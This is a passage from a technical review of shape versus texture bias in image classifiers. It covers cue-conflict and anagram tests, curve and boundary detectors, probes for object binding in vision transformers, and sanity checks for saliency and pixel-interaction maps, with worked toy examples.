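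Doshi and colleagues also ran a second analysis, which is less affected by this problem because it doesn't depend on correct labels. They compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. In the last layer of ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces still had more similar representations than other pictures, even when they showed different animals. In the last layer of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, pictures from the same category had more similar representations, and sharing pieces no longer had an effect.

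DINOv2's score fell sharply when each patch could use information only from patches up to two steps away, especially when this restriction applied to the middle layers. Blocking only those nearby patches had little effect. Recognising the whole arrangement therefore depends on information exchanged between more distant patches.

### Training that raises shape bias

In tests by Doshi and colleagues, training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed performance on the anagrams. The same was true of adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, and of a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer. Across all models, shape bias explained about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. These methods probably reduced the networks' reliance on texture more than they increased the use of whole outlines.

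*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on small cue-conflict images and found that adding language to training shifted their decisions from texture towards shape. This fits the good results of models trained with captions, but a cue-conflict test alone can't show whether the networks became better at recognising shape.

The reported shape bias can also depend on how scores from different categories are combined. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a study of training that imitates the development of human eyesight, calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median. If three categories have values of 20%, 80% and 90%, the median is 80% but the mean is 63%. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they summarise the categories in the same way.

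Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, dilated the max-pooling in a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a CNN layer. Dilation spreads out the positions the window reads, so it covers a larger area with the same number of values. The team doubled the spacing between these positions and left the network's filters unchanged. This required very little training because they retrained only the last layer.

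| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues describe this as a shift towards shape. However, they did not run a cue-conflict test, and a network that had only lost fine detail would also do worse on textures and dog breeds. The gains are also small. The improvement on silhouettes is about 7 of 1,400 images.

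They recommend the change for datasets whose images barely alter when fine detail is smoothed away, with a similarity score above 0.8. Sketches and anime faces both pass this threshold, but accuracy fell on both. The original network learned its filters on ImageNet, which is also the source of the dog photographs, so some of the large drop in accuracy on the dogs may come from disturbing features that already suited those images.

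### Backgrounds

A network can also classify an object by the textures or shapes around it. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets largely ignored the forest behind a deer, but often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of something green, because anglers like to pose with their catch.

ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, tests whether a network relies on objects or their backgrounds by separating the two and recombining them. If a network keeps the object's label when the background changes, it relies mainly on the foreground. Doshi and colleagues found that models with high anagram scores also tended to rely more on the foreground, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with only 0.32 for shape bias. Models that use global shape more seem to use the foreground more too, but the models also differ in size and training data, either of which could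 improve both.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues removed the background from the texture-shape conflict by filling an object's silhouette with the texture of another class and leaving everything outside it white. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' argument that texture in the background inflated the original result. But a filled silhouette also has a much cleaner outline than a stylised picture and lacks the contours inside the object, so the background may not be the reason.

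### What interactions at edges imply

Singhvi and colleagues found low interactions at edge pixels and higher ones inside objects. This does not imply that their ViTs neglect outlines and combine surface pixels into textures, as two tiny classifiers illustrate. Both take 4 by 4 images whose pixels are black or white, and masking replaces a pixel with grey.

The outline classifier detects a white square outline. It adds 1 for every white pixel on the border of the picture and subtracts 1 for every white pixel among the four in the middle. Black and grey pixels count as 0. The stripe classifier adds 1 for every black pixel with a white pixel immediately to its right. Its test picture has columns that alternate between black and white, starting with black on the left.

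To test whether arrangement matters, cut each picture into four 2 by 2 tiles and swap the tiles diagonally:

| | Outline classifier | Stripe classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 12 | 8 |
| Score after swapping tiles | 4 | 8 |
| Interaction between two neighbouring pixels | 0 | +1 for each black-white pair |

The outline classifier depends entirely on the arrangement of the pixels, but none of them interact. Each pixel contributes a fixed amount, and the weights for each position store the outline. This works only when the object is always in the same place, as it roughly is in MNIST. A network needs nonlinear steps to find an outline anywhere in a photograph, but once it has found the parts of the outline, their contributions may still add up nearly independently.

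The stripe classifier responds only to texture, and rearranging the tiles doesn't change its score, yet its pixels interact. The score is 8 with a black-white pair intact and 7 with either or both of those pixels masked, so the second difference is 8 − 7 − 7 + 7 = +1. A texture classifier can also be additive. For example, one that recognises rapeseed by counting yellow pixels has no interactions.

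Low interactions at edges therefore do not show that a network neglects shape or relies on texture. High interactions inside an object are also ambiguous, because they could come from a texture, an eye or the network's reaction to grey dots.

BagNets show that additivity between pixels and reliance on texture are separate properties. Two pixels at least 33 rows or columns apart never share a patch in BagNet-33, so their interaction in the logits is exactly zero. Within a patch, pixels can interact in any way, whether they form a beak or a piece of fur. In principle, such a network could produce the same map of interactions between neighbouring pixels as a ViT that also uses global shape. Averaging over 5 by 5 squares, as in the first experiment of Singhvi and colleagues, would miss the long-range interactions that DINOv2 must use to solve the anagrams.

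Brendel and Bethge looked for longer-range interactions in ordinary CNNs. They masked many separate patches, first one at a time and then all together, and correlated the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For VGG-16, the two were strongly correlated when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed stronger interactions. This is weaker evidence of additivity than it seems, because the correlation would be perfect even if the joint effect were always twice the sum. An additive VGG-16 could also be sensitive to position, like the outline classifier. The evidence that VGG-16 largely ignores arrangement comes from the scrambled photographs.

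To test directly whether interactions at edges are connected with texture bias, one could measure them on the same photographs in two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet (22% shape bias) and one on Stylized-ImageNet (81%). Stylised training hardly improves the use of global shape, so the comparison should also include two ViTs of the same size with very different anagram scores, such as the label-trained ViT-B/16 and SigLIP.

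## What the units and layers inside vision models encode about edges and boundaries

Researchers can read every number that a network calculates between the pixels and the class scores. They have found units that detect curves and object boundaries, even in CNNs that classify mostly by texture. In ViTs, they can often tell from the internal representations of two patches whether both belong to the same object. It is harder to show that the networks use any of this information to calculate the class scores.

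### Edge filters and curve detectors

The edge filters in a CNN's first layer are often Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one angle. Units that respond to curves appear a few layers later. InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet, has them in four consecutive layers. The third of these layers has ten, each responding to curves at a different orientation.

*Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examines one of the ten units closely with several methods, since each method has its own weakness. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the unit respond more strongly. For this unit, it produced a curve. That is causal evidence, because the pixels were changed only in ways that raised the response, but it shows only what drives the unit to its maximum. The photographs that activate a unit most show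 how it behaves on real images, but they can be misleading. Many of those for this unit contained clocks, so on that evidence alone it could have been a clock detector.

Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses came mostly from curves, while the far more common weak responses had more varied causes. When he and his colleagues weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Simple drawings of curves raised the response up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could change the response sharply.

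Researchers can also test an explanation of how a unit works by using it to rebuild the unit. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following their explanation of how InceptionV1 detects curves. These hand-set units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the learned ones did, which would be unlikely if the explanation were badly wrong.

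The curve units respond to curves largely regardless of surface texture. But GoogLeNet favoured texture over shape in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test, so a network can evidently detect contours well and still classify mostly by texture.

### Texture as a cue to a boundary

InceptionV1 also has 15 units that compare the amount of fine detail on two sides of a line. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues traced how these units work. In the layers below, one group of units responds to fine detail and another to smooth areas, both at any orientation. A high-low frequency detector adds the fine-detail responses on one side to the smoothness responses on the other, and subtracts the responses to the opposite arrangement.

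Suppose each side of a small area has a fine-detail score *F* and a smoothness score *S*, each either 0 or 1. A unit that looks for fine detail on the left calculates

*F*(left) − *F*(right) + *S*(right) − *S*(left)

and replaces negative results with zero. A mirror-image unit looks for fine detail on the right. If a unit in the next layer adds the two together, it responds to a change in either direction:

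| Left side | Right side | Unit | Mirror-image unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | Blurred grass | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blurred grass | Fur | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fur | Fur | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred grass | Blurred grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is high at the animal's outline and zero inside the fur, although fur is full of luminance edges. Many of the real boundary detectors in the next layer work roughly like this, responding regardless of which side has the detail. They also use ordinary edges and colour contrasts, and at least one responds to the ends of lines. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

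The detectors also respond to changes in fine detail that aren't object boundaries, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. Because they rely on differences in detail, they should miss a boundary between two equally furry animals, so the network needs the other cues as well. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network.

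These units complicate the behavioural tests, because a network may need texture to find a shape. Smoothing an animal's fur removes a cue to its outline. Style transfer textures the background as well as the object, so the fine detail no longer changes much at the object's edge. A CNN that fails to classify such a picture by shape may have had trouble finding the shape.

### Features spread over several units

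Studying one unit at a time misses features that a network spreads over several units. Researchers look for these with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used this method to find curve features that no single unit represents. It also found that some units with no obvious meaning help to represent interpretable features.

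In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that even a longer list of separate curve features divides up something continuous. Their method groups features into blocks, so that the position within a block can vary smoothly, for example with a curve's orientation. According to their analysis, the curve units of InceptionV1 all read from a single continuous range of curves. On artificial data that the team built to match the method's assumptions, it recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each component, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder.

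Fel and colleagues also found features for lighting and shadows in DINOv3, a recent ViT trained on unlabelled images. A model could use such a feature to distinguish shadow edges from object boundaries, but finding the features doesn't show that DINOv3 does this.

### Decoding outlines, shape and texture from each layer

Researchers can also freeze a network and train a small decoder to predict something from one of its layers, without interpreting the units. This works for boundaries, which *High-for-Low and Low-for-High* (Bertasius, Shi and Torresani, 2015) predicted from the features of a network trained only to classify objects. At the time, most boundary detectors used only low-level features such as colour and texture.

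Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, decoded two kinds of mask from each of the five stages of a ResNet-50. An object mask separates objects from background, while a class mask also gives the class of every pixel. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories and given here as a percentage:

| Source of the features | Object mask | Class mask |
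|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| All five stages | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Last layer, untrained network | 48.0 | 6.1 |

The network encodes where objects are before it encodes their class. Stage 4 is as good as stage 5 for the object mask but much worse for the class mask. The early scores look better than they are, because a decoder can score well above zero without finding any objects. If objects cover a quarter of a picture, labelling everything as background scores 75 for the background and 0 for the object, or 37.5 on average. Stage 1 scores only a little more than that, and less than the last layer of a network with random weights. Its score is low partly because early units respond to only small areas of the picture, so a small decoder cannot combine their outputs into a whole object.

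The decoded outlines also seem to depend on texture. When Islam and colleagues used style transfer to replace the textures in the test photographs, the object masks decoded from the ImageNet-trained network scored 45.7, while those from a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3. This fits the idea that CNNs use changes in texture to find outlines. But the decoders were probably trained only on ordinary photographs, so the ImageNet-trained network could still have encoded the outlines in a form the decoders were not trained to extract.

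The team also estimated how much of each stage encodes shape and how much texture. They compared responses to the same object in two textures, and to two objects in the same texture. A unit counts towards shape if its responses stay similar when only the texture changes. In the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the estimate for shape rose from 12.5% in stage 1 to 17.0% in stage 5, while texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. With training on Stylized-ImageNet, the stage 5 estimates were 26.2% for shape and 23.3% for texture.

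"Shape" in these estimates can include small contours as well as global shape, because two pictures of the same object in different textures share both. A BagNet whose units each see only 9 by 9 pixels still scored 13.5% for shape in its last stage, so much of the 17.0% in the ordinary ResNet-50 could also be local.

### Information that a network contains but may not use

Decoding can succeed even when the network's own classification ignores the information. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained linear decoders on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, using the frozen layers of two ImageNet-trained CNNs. Random guessing among the 16 categories is correct 6.25% of the time. The first two columns of figures show how often a decoder recovered the shape or the texture from the convolutional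 layers, and the last shows how often the network itself gave the category of the shape:

| Network | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Network's own answer matches the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% |

In AlexNet, the shape was easier to decode than the texture, but the network still chose the texture more often.

A decoder can recover shape from a layer even when the network classifies by texture, because the decoder learns its own weights. Suppose a layer contains one number for "cat shape" and another for "elephant texture", and both are 1. If the network's last layer multiplies shape by 1 and texture by 5, the network answers "elephant", with a score of 5 against 1 for "cat". A decoder trained on shape labels can ignore the texture number and answer "cat". It would do just as well if the network's last layer multiplied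 shape by 0, even though shape would then have no effect on the network's answer.

Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in the layers after the convolutions. In ResNet-50, this happened at the step that averages each feature over all positions. Averaging removes information about how the features were arranged, so later layers cannot use any shape information that depended on that arrangement.

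To test whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Islam and colleagues did part of this by keeping only the units most specific to shape or to texture. The texture units gave better masks in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while the shape units gave better masks in the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. But they trained new decoders for these masks, so the result doesn't show which units the networks used for classification.

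### Whether two patches belong to the same object

An outline separates one object from its surroundings, so a network that represents objects should also represent which parts of the image belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this information in ViTs. They trained a decoder, or probe, to predict from the descriptions of two patches whether both lie on the same object. The training images came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. For descriptions *x* and *y*, the probe calculates

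*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*

and converts the result into a probability. It multiplies each number in one description by each number in the other, weights the products using the learned table *W*, and adds them up. A probe that only added a separate score for each patch did much worse. This is unsurprising, since belonging to the same object is a relation between two patches.

In DINOv2-Large, the predecessor of DINOv3, the probe was correct for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" is correct for 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. A simple threshold on the distance between the two descriptions reaches 77.2%. The result varied with the training method:

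| Model | What it learned from | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching altered views of unlabelled images | 90.2% |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet class labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-Large | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four models are large ViTs, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong same-object signal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CLIP. To match DINOv2's patch size, Li and colleagues cut each picture into several crops and ran CLIP on each one separately. Patches in different crops could not exchange information, which may have lowered CLIP's score.

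The signal also changes from layer to layer. In a test picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, DINOv2-Large's early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, its middle layers grouped the patches of each object, and its late layers increasingly treated all the red cars as one. The late layers also contained less information about each patch's position, which a ViT needs to tell identical patches apart.

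To test whether the model uses the signal, the team isolated the part of each description that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches in layer 18. They then trained new decoders for segmentation, which labels every pixel. Scores fell from 44.1 to 39.2 for labelling pixels by class and from 35.1 to 28.2 for separating individual objects. The shuffling also made the model worse at its original training task, raising its loss from 0.618 to 0.675. Shuffling any equally large part of the descriptions might cause similar damage, so the experiment needs that comparison. Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks, and they did not test classification.

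Patches exchanged more information in the middle layers when the probe classified them as being on the same object. But the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20 in a simple picture of two cars and a boat, so the probe's output explains at most about 4% of the variation in how much information the patches exchanged.

### Distance and class in the same-object signal

More recent work suggests that much of the signal reflects nearness and class. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested pairs of patches from the same object at different distances. In DINOv3, the probe's probability that they belonged together fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to between 0.52 and 0.58 for those 15 to 22 apart, depending on the size of the object. Across several models and datasets, the decline roughly follows

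*a* · e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance in patches. On COCO, *λ* was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance shrinks by 63% every 5.5 patches and the probability levels off at 0.43.

Singal interprets this floor as a part of the signal that follows class. Even at matched distances, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A rule based on the similarity of the descriptions had a gap of only about 5 to 6 points. The floor is harder to interpret because the probe trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.43 leans slightly towards "different". Unless equally distant patches on different objects score lower, the floor doesn't show that distant parts of an object remain linked.

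The preprint supports the earlier comparison of training methods. On COCO, the CLIP probe ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 85% of the time. The MAE probe did so 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

### Boundary features and classification

A ViT's boundary features can matter more for segmentation than for classification. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from DINOv2. They then trained linear decoders for several tasks and calculated each feature's importance from its average activation and the weight the decoder gave it. Segmentation relied on features that respond along boundaries. Classification drew on a wider range, including "Elsewhere" features, which respond everywhere except on the object being classified.

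A feature can respond in a different part of the image from whatever causes the response. If an Elsewhere feature for rabbits responds on the grass only when there is a rabbit in the picture, masking the rabbit changes the response on the grass. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the images or patches where a feature responds most strongly, the usual way to interpret it, may fail for features that are not localised.

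### Interactions within an object and across its boundary

If a ViT exchanges more information between patches of the same object and its class scores depend on that exchange, two patches within an object should interact more strongly than two patches equally far apart but on opposite sides of its boundary. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal measured how input patches interact in a class score, so their work does not test this prediction.

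The edge measurements by Singhvi and colleagues are only loosely relevant. Edge pixels interacted more strongly with the foreground, which fits the prediction if those pixels lay on the object's side of the boundary, but the preprint does not specify whether they did.

Even a clear difference would not prove that the model groups patches into objects, because the simplified boundary detector from the table above gives the same pattern. Suppose masking turns an area into smooth grey. In the middle of the fur, the detector's response is 0 with both sides visible, 2 with either side masked and 0 with both masked, so the second difference is 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4. At the outline, masking the blurred grass changes nothing, because grey is also smooth. The response is 2 with both sides visible, 2 with only the fur, 0 with only the grass and 0 with neither, so the second difference is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0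 = 0.

A network can therefore detect a boundary by comparing its two sides and still show no interaction across it. But the example masks whole areas, which leaves them smooth. A single grey pixel on smooth grass would add fine detail.

A direct test could use the outlines in ADE20K to select pairs of patches the same distance apart, some within an object and some across its boundary. Blocking the removed patches from the exchange of information would avoid the grey areas. The difference between the two kinds of pair should be larger in DINOv2 than in MAE, each with a classifier trained on top. Shuffling the same-object part of DINOv2's descriptions should then reduce the difference more than shuffling a random part of the same size.

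## Tests of whether an edge-like map comes from the model or from the image

The interaction maps of Singhvi and colleagues show the outlines of the original pictures, but a map can show outlines that don't depend on the classifier's training. Researchers showed this in 2018 for saliency maps, which give one score per pixel, and devised checks for it. No known study has applied those checks to pairwise pixel interactions. Some algebra suggests that contrast in the pictures could produce part of the edge pattern, though probably not all of it on MNIST.

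### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a plain edge detector on photographs and compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The edge detector's output closely resembled some of the maps and even seemed to highlight the features a classifier would need. Since the edge detector has no access to the classifier, a plausible-looking map is poor evidence about a network.

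The team proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the map at each step with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change in both tests.

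| Method | What it calculates | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How sensitive the class score is to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Map hardly changes |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs change, but the picture stays visible |

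The last row is the most relevant to interactions. With these two methods, the bird in a test photograph remained recognisable after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves much of it visible. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any number. When the team compared the absolute values of the scores, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation were still similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The interaction formula of Singhvi and colleagues also discards signs.

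### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a small CNN with random weights. For each patch of the image, the map adds up the filters that responded to it, each multiplied by the weight that connects its output to the class score.

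A random filter responds only if its weights correlate positively with the patch, so the average of all the responding filters looks like the patch. The ordinary gradient multiplies these filters by positive and negative weights equally often, so their sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the sum still looks like the patch. Together, the patches reproduce the image, whichever class score is used.

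This works because CNN filters are small. A 3 by 3 colour filter has only 27 weights, and the researchers estimate that on the order of 1,000 such filters are enough for a close reconstruction. Even a network with 70,000 units, each of which takes the whole image as input, gave a worse reconstruction than a CNN with 64 filters.

Training makes the reconstruction partial because the early filters in a trained VGG-16 respond mainly to edges. Smooth patches drop out, and the result looks like a clean drawing. This drawing still contains little information about the class. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

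### Later objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. They designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the weight test on this task, highlighting both photographs in the untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one.

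This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, because training determines which patches get through the convolutional layers even if the map barely depends on the class score one starts from. But it does mean that a failed test counts against a method only for the network and task tested, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out.

Passing the test proves little either, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common score for the similarity of two maps *A* and *B*, called SSIM, contains the factor

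(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*),

where *σ*ₐᵦ is the covariance of the maps, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero and they pass easily. The gradient may owe some of its good results to being noisy. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient in the weight test, but better when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the picture and checked whether the score dropped where the map predicted.

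They also found that randomising a network from the top layer down leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, randomising a layer left the class scores correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. ViTs also have skip connections, so a test of an interaction map should randomise every layer, including the one that turns image patches into vectors.

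*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to it. The paper suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which fits the objection about noise.

The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new kind of ViT, found little similarity after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Given the objections above, low similarity supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

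*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) comes closest to a test on interactions. It randomised all the weights of a small network and found that game-theoretic attribution maps degraded completely. However, it used synthetic pictures, and the maps did not show interactions between pairs of pixels.

### How contrast enters an interaction

The following argument is reasoning from the definition of an interaction, not a finding from an experiment. Let *f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) be the class score as a function of two pixels, with all the others fixed, and let *r* be the reference value. Write *a* = *xᵢ* − *r* and *b* = *xⱼ* − *r*. To second order around the point where both pixels equal *r*,

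*f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) ≈ *f*(*r*, *r*) + *fᵢa* + *fⱼb* + ½*fᵢᵢa*² + ½*fⱼⱼb*² + *fᵢⱼab*,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives. Masking pixel *j* sets *b* to zero and leaves the terms in *a* alone, and masking pixel *i* does the reverse. In the second difference these terms cancel, as does *f*(*r*, *r*), so the interaction is approximately

*fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *r*)(*xⱼ* − *r*).

The first factor, the mixed derivative, comes from the classifier, while the other two come from the image and the choice of reference. Each colour pixel has three values, so a pair has nine such terms. The approximation is rough because replacing a white pixel with dark grey is not a small change.

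Now suppose that the mixed derivative is the same everywhere, so that the classifier treats no region specially. In MNIST, a stroke has a value of about 1.0, its grey rim about 0.4 and the background 0, and the mean over the dataset is about 0.13. For two pixels of the same kind, the product of the last two factors is:

| Pair | Product with *r* = 0.13 |
|---|---|
| Two stroke pixels | 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76 |
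| Two rim pixels | 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.07 |
| Two background pixels | (−0.13) × (−0.13) ≈ 0.02 |

Contrast alone would therefore make interactions at the rim about a tenth as strong as those inside the stroke, which agrees with half of the preprint's result. But the preprint also reports that interactions at the rim are weaker than those in the background, which contrast alone would not cause. Either the classifier's own mixed derivative is lower at edges, or something else in the masking procedure weakens the interactions there.

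In the second experiment, edge pixels interacted most strongly with nearby foreground pixels. On MNIST, contrast alone would also put foreground pixels first. The same products give 0.27 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23 for a rim pixel and a stroke pixel, compared with 0.07 for two rim pixels and 0.04, ignoring the sign, for a rim pixel and a background pixel.

### Edges in a network that has learned nothing

Besides its contrast, a picture can shape the map through which ReLUs it activates. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an edge. The gradient map therefore shows edges even though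 the network is untrained.

A similar calculation is possible for interactions. Take a single row of pixels, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a network that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The unmasked row scores 1, for the one step from dark to bright. With a mid-grey reference of 0.5, three pairs of neighbours give:

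| Pair | Neither masked | Left masked | Right masked | Both masked | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dark pixels, far from the edge | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The two pixels at the edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two bright pixels, far from the edge | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A grey dot in a flat area creates a new step. At the edge, it only divides the existing step into two smaller ones with the same total. An edge pixel still interacts with the neighbour on its own side, so its average over both neighbours is 0.25 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 in the flat areas. This invented network does not represent objects, but its interactions are weaker at edges than on either side because the changed pixel blends in, which is much the same reason Singhvi and colleagues suggest for their ViTs.

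With MNIST's values and a reference of 0.13, it is less clear whether edges come out weakest. The average is 0.87 inside a stroke, 0.135 at the grey rim and 0.13 in the background, so the rim is not weaker than the background. But the background pixel next to the rim gets only 0.065. The result depends on whether that pixel counts as edge or background, which the preprint does not explain.

The example also depends on a filter whose weights add up to zero. Most random filters don't have this property, and a ViT is far more complicated, so only a measurement can show what an untrained ViT would do.

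### The choice of reference value

If the contrast term matters, changing the reference should change which region looks weakest. Assuming again that the classifier treats all regions alike, the products for pairs of the same kind are:

| Reference | Stroke | Rim | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0 |
| MNIST mean (0.13) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
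| White (1) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

With mid-grey, contrast alone makes the edge the weakest of the three. This could matter for CIFAR-100, because the average colour of a large set of photographs is usually middling. In a picture 32 pixels wide, many edge pixels blend the object with the background, so their colours often lie between the two and may be closer to the average than either. The contrast explanation is therefore harder to rule out for the photographs than for the digits.

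Singhvi and colleagues report similar results with zero and the mean as references. This is some reassurance, but it is a weak test because on MNIST the two references are only 0.13 apart and rank the regions in the same order. "Zero" is also ambiguous. Many networks subtract an average colour from the picture before the first layer, and setting a pixel to zero after that step makes it that average colour, not black.

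Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. Singhvi and colleagues decided against it, but it would be a useful second measurement because it reverses the contrast term. A three-pixel blur changes the pixels on either side of a sharp step from 0 to 1 by a third, which gives a product of 0.11, and leaves flat areas unchanged. Contrast would therefore make edges the strongest region. If edges remained the weakest under both the mean and a blur, contrast could hardly be the cause.

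A learned replacement uses a generative model to fill in the missing pixel from the rest of the picture. In a flat area it would restore almost the original colour, and it could also continue a simple outline across the gap. Interactions might then be small in both places, which would avoid artificial dots but make the map depend on how well the generative model reconstructs outlines.

Masking whole patches out of a ViT's attention requires no replacement colour, so the contrast term disappears. This would be a practical check on the edge result when each patch covers only two by two pixels of the original MNIST digit, although a network trained on complete images may behave oddly when patches are missing.

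### A planted shortcut

Another test is to train a classifier on a shortcut and check whether the map follows it. Mehrotra and colleagues used DecoyMNIST to test H-Sets, their method for finding groups of interacting pixels, in this way. In this version of MNIST, each training picture contains a patch correlated with the label, so a network can classify the picture without using the digit. An edge detector would outline both the digit and the patch, while a map that reflects what the network uses should favour the patch.

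H-Sets marked the patch as highly salient. The evidence is one figure without scores, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much weight the digit still received. The test was needed because H-Sets groups pixels with a separate segmentation model, which could have imposed object outlines on the map. In other experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues ran H-Sets without segmentation and found similar faithfulness scores in most of the ImageNet networks, which also suggests that segmentation does not determine the result.

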